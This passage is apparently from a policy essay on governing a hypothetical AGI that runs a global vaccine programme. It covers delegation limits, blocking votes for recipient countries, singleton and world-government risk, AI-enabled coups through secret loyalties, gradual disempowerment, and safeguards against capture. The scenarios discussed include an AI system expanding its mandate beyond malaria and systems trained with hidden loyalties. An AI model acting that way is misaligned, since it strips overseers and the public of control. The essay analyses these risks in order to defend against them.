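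The tribunal must also be able to suspend the rule behind a bad decision. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to claim debts from people on welfare. From 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, which ran until 2019. Each ruling helped only the person in that case, and thousands of others kept receiving demands.

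Taking back delegated decisions needs more preparation. The AGI's mandate should expire after six months, the term limit of a Roman dictator, unless the ministry renews it. That works only if the ministry can still make the decisions itself. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive delay and bypass it until nobody has the skill or standing to object. In Sahoo's simulation, the usual safeguards postpone the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These numbers reflect his assumptions and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills. Sahoo would similarly require people to deliberate over important decisions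 themselves, even if that is slower. A ministry could allocate all its doses without the AGI for one month a year and accept a somewhat worse result.

At the highest level of authority, the AGI makes binding decisions, such as ordering one country to give two million vaccine doses to its neighbour. A long record of good decisions, including some made during emergencies, would be necessary but would not answer Estlund's objection. Each country's parliament would also have to ratify a treaty specifying which orders the AGI could give and on what principles. A court of human judges would need the power to suspend an order before any doses left the country, because nobody can take back a vaccine once it has been given. The treaty should cover a single vaccine and end on a fixed date, and a country that wrongly lost a case should get extra doses from the next shipment.

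Current evidence doesn't come close to justifying this last step, and the programme may never need it. If countries want binding orders, a council of their health ministers could issue them on the AGI's recommendation. That would be slower, but it would keep most of the benefit of the AGI's planning, and people could question the ministers, sue them and remove them from office.

### Seats for the people affected

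Such a council could still leave out the people whose children need the vaccine. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with a 2024 essay by Sam Altman. People suffering from disease and poverty in developing countries appear prominently in both, but as beneficiaries of a future designed by others. Barkett cites research suggesting that people in those countries tend to care more about caution, fairness and local control than Amodei and Altman do in their essays. An international programme could easily repeat this imbalance, though two essays by executives cannot show how it would treat poor countries. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by the United Nations, has warned that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

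Consultation alone would not correct this, because organisers can ignore what they hear. Affected people need votes that can block a decision. The Global Fund's board is a useful model, with ten voting seats for donors, including companies and foundations, and ten for the countries and communities that use the money, including charities and people living with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. A decision generally needs two-thirds of each group, so any four of the recipients' ten seats can block a plan that every donor supports. A council for the vaccine programme could use the same rule for its budget, its objective and any move up the ladder. Deadlock would be more likely, so the council should agree on a default in advance, such as dividing doses by the number of children at risk.

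Delegates also need expert help to judge what they vote on. A delegate from Malawi who received a thousand pages of model results the night before a meeting could do little more than approve them. The programme should pay for analysts who work only for the recipients, and let them run the AGI with different assumptions to see which districts gain or lose.

A government's seat does not help a minority that the government neglects, so individuals need their own way to complain. In 1993 the World Bank created an Inspection Panel, which lets people who think a bank project has harmed them ask for an independent investigation without their government's permission. The panel can embarrass the bank but cannot order it to stop a project or pay compensation. For the vaccine programme, a similar panel should be able to send a mobile clinic with doses from the reserve. It would have to take complaints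 by phone and in local languages, and protect callers' names, since people in a village that a hostile government has left off the map may be afraid to complain in public.

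## Concentration of power, and the case for several systems or none

Blocking votes and complaints panels protect people in a vaccine programme only while somebody can enforce their decisions. If the project that owned the AGI became stronger than every government, it could ignore any vote it disliked.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government would be one, and so would a global dictatorship or an AI that nobody could overrule. A singleton could arise if someone gained a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. The main fear is lock-in, when a regime or a set of values becomes impossible to change. This can happen even with good intentions. Health researchers cut their disability weight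 for blindness from 0.6 to 0.2, but a global AGI built to defend its original objective might have kept the old weight forever.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having founded one. Their reasoning runs as follows:

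1. Engineers manage to align AGI.
2. The project has to decide whom the AGI obeys when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which then controls this system and the ones it goes on to build.
3. AI takes over AI research and improves so fast that AGI soon leads to superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
4. Unless others act quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

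The project could still give power back, for example by sharing the model weights with other governments, but that would be its own choice. MacAskill and Hadshar call the scenario speculative and hold their conclusions about it weakly.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside help. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If progress then stops at some ceiling, the rival catches up six months later. If the project needs foreign chips, factories or minerals, foreigners can also refuse to provide them.

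Some scholars doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to steal any advantage before long. History offers some support for these doubts, since the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. But it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and a superintelligence might turn a lead into usable weapons much faster. A decisive advantage is far from certain, but it would be reckless for a project not to plan for one.

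International ownership could make such an advantage more likely. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company has the least chance of ruling the world, because its government is far stronger and can step in. Other countries can check a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until they get the model's weights. A coalition of states is harder to check because it has more military power, may include the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer rivals outside.

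### How many leaders would have to collude

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, because its members can stop one another from abusing power. They guess that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If n leaders had to work together to do so, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

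This calculation assumes that leaders go bad independently. A war scare, an authoritarian movement that spreads across borders or an AI that advises all of them could make several go bad at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a common cause makes all four go bad, the risk rises to about 5.2 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016), more than thirty times the original figure.

| Leaders who must collude | Risk if they are independent (%) | Risk with a 5% common cause (%) |
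|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0064 | 5.0 |

When leaders' failures have a common cause, requiring six leaders instead of four makes almost no difference. It would help more to choose members that are unlikely to fail together, such as those that hold elections in different years and take advice from different AI systems.

The model also assumes that only one particular group of four could seize the project. If any four of the nine founders could do so, the relevant figure is the chance that at least four of the nine leaders have authoritarian aims, which is 8.6 per cent even without a common cause. Not every such group would collude, since aspiring dictators have good reason to distrust one another.

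If one member can decide alone, the risk is again 20 per cent. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could make ordinary decisions by itself. If hiring security staff counted as an ordinary decision, an American president could fill the data centres with guards loyal to the president and then ignore the rules on major decisions. The risk also grows with time, because leaders change. At 20 per cent each, the chance that at least one of four successive leaders has authoritarian aims is 59 per cent.

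An international project that one member really controls could be more dangerous than an openly national one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a national project has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of abusing it, for a combined risk of 6 per cent. A coalition might have a 50 per cent chance of gaining the advantage but only a 5 per cent chance of abusing it, for a combined risk of 2.5 per cent. If one member really controls the coalition, the chance of abuse rises to 20 per cent and the combined risk to 10 per cent.

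### Routes to abuse

A member state could seize the project by sending soldiers into the data centres on its territory. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the mostly British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France invaded with Israel but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. If the United States took over an AGI project's data centres, the other members would be in a much weaker position than Britain and France were.

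Staff or contractors could capture the project without any soldiers. Under MacAskill's plan, engineers at the AI companies developing the system would understand it much better than the officials supervising them. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the change was so crude. They might not have noticed a change that made the system slightly more favourable to one contractor or country.

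Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more dangerous version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI soldiers and officials loyal to one leader would not refuse. Engineers might also give a system a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to the systems it helped train. Or a few people might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup that nobody else could foresee.

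A project set up to provide public goods may also come to be used for policing. Singapore's government introduced a contact-tracing app in 2020 and told people that it would use their data only to fight Covid-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could obtain the data and had already used it in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited this use to serious crimes. An AGI working on malaria would need to know where people travel, and a government hunting for rebels would want the same information. A project with a monopoly on AGI would have to do some policing anyway, because it could keep the monopoly only by finding and stopping other people's training runs.

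Finally, people could lose control gradually without anyone seizing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes permanent disempowerment as a sequence in which people hand over important decisions, lose real influence and then lose any realistic means of getting it back. They might remain healthy and prosperous throughout. Handing over decisions need not lead to this outcome, because people may keep the power to replace the system. But governments have usually had to pay some attention to their people's wishes because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines met those needs, a government could end malaria and still have little reason to consider what its people wanted.

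### The older debate about world government

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a league of separate states to one world power. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. An AGI that could watch every province at once might keep laws in force across the whole territory, so the despotism might last.

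In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) worried about this kind of permanence. He thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian rule. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, as China did after Mao. In the extracts in *What the Future Holds*, he argues that totalitarian states that isolate their future leaders fall behind their rivals, but contact with freer countries weakens those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals and no freer countries to influence its future leaders. He therefore considered world government the main political danger, and any technology that solved the succession problem the main technological one. An AI that never died and kept its founder's values might be such a technology.

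Caplan, quoted in Econlib (2008), put the chance at 5 per cent that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. His history is more useful than his number because, although it covers only a few regimes, it identifies a clear reason why outside competition matters.

Rivals also give ordinary people somewhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government, and that voters would know even less about its work than they do about their own government's. The argument comes from supporters of globalisation, so it does not depend on nationalism. The point about leaving is weaker for people who cannot leave now, such as a Malawian farmer whom no rich country will admit.

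Bostrom made the best-known case on the other side in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that humanity might invent something so destructive and so easy to make that separate governments could not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would release an engineered pandemic. If only 30,000 people can make one, probably none of them would release it. If cheap AI lets a billion people make one, about a hundred would. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* summarises his argument as saying that states would then need far greater powers, including global surveillance, to keep such a technology from destroying civilisation. Bostrom did not claim to know that such an invention is coming.

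The same essay replies that mass surveillance helps only if governments use it to stop the pandemic and do not do more harm with it later, and that better vaccines and protective equipment might work instead. Governments can also monitor a few critical points rather than everyone, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Bostrom's argument supports global rules for a handful of extremely dangerous technologies, but it offers much less support for a single authority over health budgets or farming.

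### No AGI, one or several

The case for building no AGI is that nobody knows how to make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's call for designs cites its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who argues that people should not build AGI unless they can make it safe, loyal and beneficial. Such a ban would still allow narrow tools and general models that people can control.

However, waiting would lead to deaths that an AGI could have prevented. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If an AGI would have prevented a fifth of these deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these numbers, waiting is clearly better, provided the ban does make extinction less likely. A ban that only careful developers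 obeyed could make it more likely.

A single project could end the race between developers. A developer can spend six months testing a system if its lead is a year, but not if its lead is two weeks. Forethought values a monopoly mainly for this extra time, and thinks that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. A monopoly would also make it easier to protect the model weights and to delay military uses in favour of beneficial ones. MacAskill accepts that it could bring less innovation, more bureaucracy and more opportunities to abuse power than well-regulated private companies would.

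Aguirre points out that even a perfectly obedient AGI would quickly give whoever operated it too much power. Other states would see it as a threat to their existence and might try to destroy it. The great powers would therefore have to cooperate before anyone built it, or hand it to a new global institution immediately afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that excluded countries might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb data centres. This is one reason they would share the benefits with those countries.

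They would nevertheless limit control to a coalition of democracies. They argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, whereas including all of humanity adds only about another factor of ten. This is reasonable as an argument about moral views, since a few hundred million people probably hold most of the views found among eight billion. But it is a poor argument about interests, because very few people in the nine rich founding countries are likely to die of malaria, even if their opinions about it vary widely.

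With several AGIs, governments could play developers off against each other, and a ministry could ask a second system to check the first one's vaccine plan. A reader who commented on MacAskill and Hadshar's note makes the related argument that global institutions should survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially failures with a common cause. But separate systems may make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. A ministry would get a better second opinion from a system with different training data, or from its own planners.

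The main danger of several projects is a race between them. Rendall and colleagues identify three risks. At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race. A race could also lead to war, because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Both sides might therefore expect to win, or one might attack for fear of falling behind. Finally, developers who hurry could lose control of their systems, in which case no side would win. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint might prompt it to start.

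Fear of a singleton also drives the race. A government that expects the winner to rule the world will take risks that it would not take for a slightly better medical model. Developers have more reason to slow down if they believe that several systems will coexist and that no lead will be decisive. Several AGIs with shared limits on the most dangerous training therefore seem a better aim than one AGI for everybody, unless an intelligence explosion is so fast that any lead becomes decisive. In that case, states would have to limit training before the explosion began, because they might not have time afterwards.

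### Whether climate, poverty and disease need a single general system

Narrow tools already do a good deal of the work in medicine. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which researchers anywhere can look up for free. AlphaFold cannot run a company or plan a coup. Rentosertib, the lung drug, also came from specialised tools. Narrow tools can still be dangerous. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported setting a drug-design program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

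A general system would help most with research that crosses fields, or where nobody yet knows which tool to build. The century of progress in a decade that Amodei describes depends on AI that can choose its own questions. A poor country may not have the ten teams of experts that ten narrow tools need, but one general assistant could help a small ministry use all ten. These are good arguments for general AI, but they don't show that the world should have only one such system. Several laboratories could work on a tuberculosis vaccine at the same time, and if one followed a mistaken theory, another might not.

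Poverty gives even less reason to build a singleton. The model that helped Togo find poor households from phone data was a narrow tool, and the main obstacle to ending extreme poverty is a lack of money. A general AI might help poor economies grow, but a project with no competitors could charge more for it.

Solar geoengineering is the strongest argument for a single decision on climate, because the planet can have only one average temperature. Cheaper batteries and cleaner cement do not require one, and competition probably helps to produce them. Even geoengineering requires only an agreement between governments, which could negotiate it with advice from several AI systems. The ozone layer began to recover under a treaty, without a world government.

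### Safeguards against capture

Time limits suit a project whose founders cannot know what the world will look like after AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace the project's initial arrangement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. But in an intelligence explosion, the project could gain a decisive advantage in the first year, and whoever controlled it would then have little reason to leave on schedule. For centuries, Rome's dictators gave up power after six months, until Sulla and Caesar had armies loyal to them personally.

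Intelsat is a less reassuring example than it seems. According to Forethought, members began negotiating its permanent rules in 1969, but the rules took effect only in 1973. Intelsat later lost ground to domestic satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001. Competition limited its power as much as any treaty did, but an AGI project with a legal monopoly would have no competitors. A time limit on the project would be stronger if it were combined with Bostrom's automatic shutdown for data centres, and if the first deadline came before the project trained anything close to superintelligence.

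Dividing control of the AGI makes it harder for anyone to seize it or give it secret loyalties. One body could set its objective, another could hold the weights and a third could run the data centres, while inspectors from several countries checked how contractors trained it. No single person or company should fill all these posts. The rules should also make it harder to extend the system's powers than to suspend them. For example, six of nine members might have to agree before the AGI received a new task, while any three could suspend that task and return it to human staff. This would slow the work somewhat and let members obstruct one another, but a suspended malaria programme could fall back on the ministries' own plans.

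MacAskill and Hadshar would also keep each country's share of the votes fixed. With one vote per person, a member could take over by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They concede that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, so this safeguard could cause a kind of lock-in unless members revised the shares periodically.

Exit rights are valuable if the country that leaves has an alternative. Britain left the European Union in 2020 with its own parliament, courts and army intact. A country that left an AGI programme would need another supplier, planners who could work without the system, and its health data back. It should have all of these, but not the model weights, because it could use them to start a race. If one project has a decisive advantage, leaving its council offers little protection, since the country would still be subject to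 the project's power. Exit rights therefore work much better when there are several systems than under a monopoly.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests a more radical option, in which the AGI gives humans the means to prevent any future AGI and then deletes itself. That would end the concentration of power in the machine, but whichever government had received those means would still have them.

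A mandate restricted to named tasks is the best protection against mission creep, but wording alone is weak. The US Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers, including the power to regulate trade between states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power let the government penalise Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, for growing too much wheat, even though he fed much of it to his own animals. The court reasoned that many such farmers together would affect the national market. A system told only to fight malaria could argue in the same way for control over roads, migration or the press, since all of them affect the disease. The mandate should therefore also limit what the system can access. A malaria system needs clinic reports, rainfall data and drug stocks, but not access to police databases, weapons or the training of its successor.
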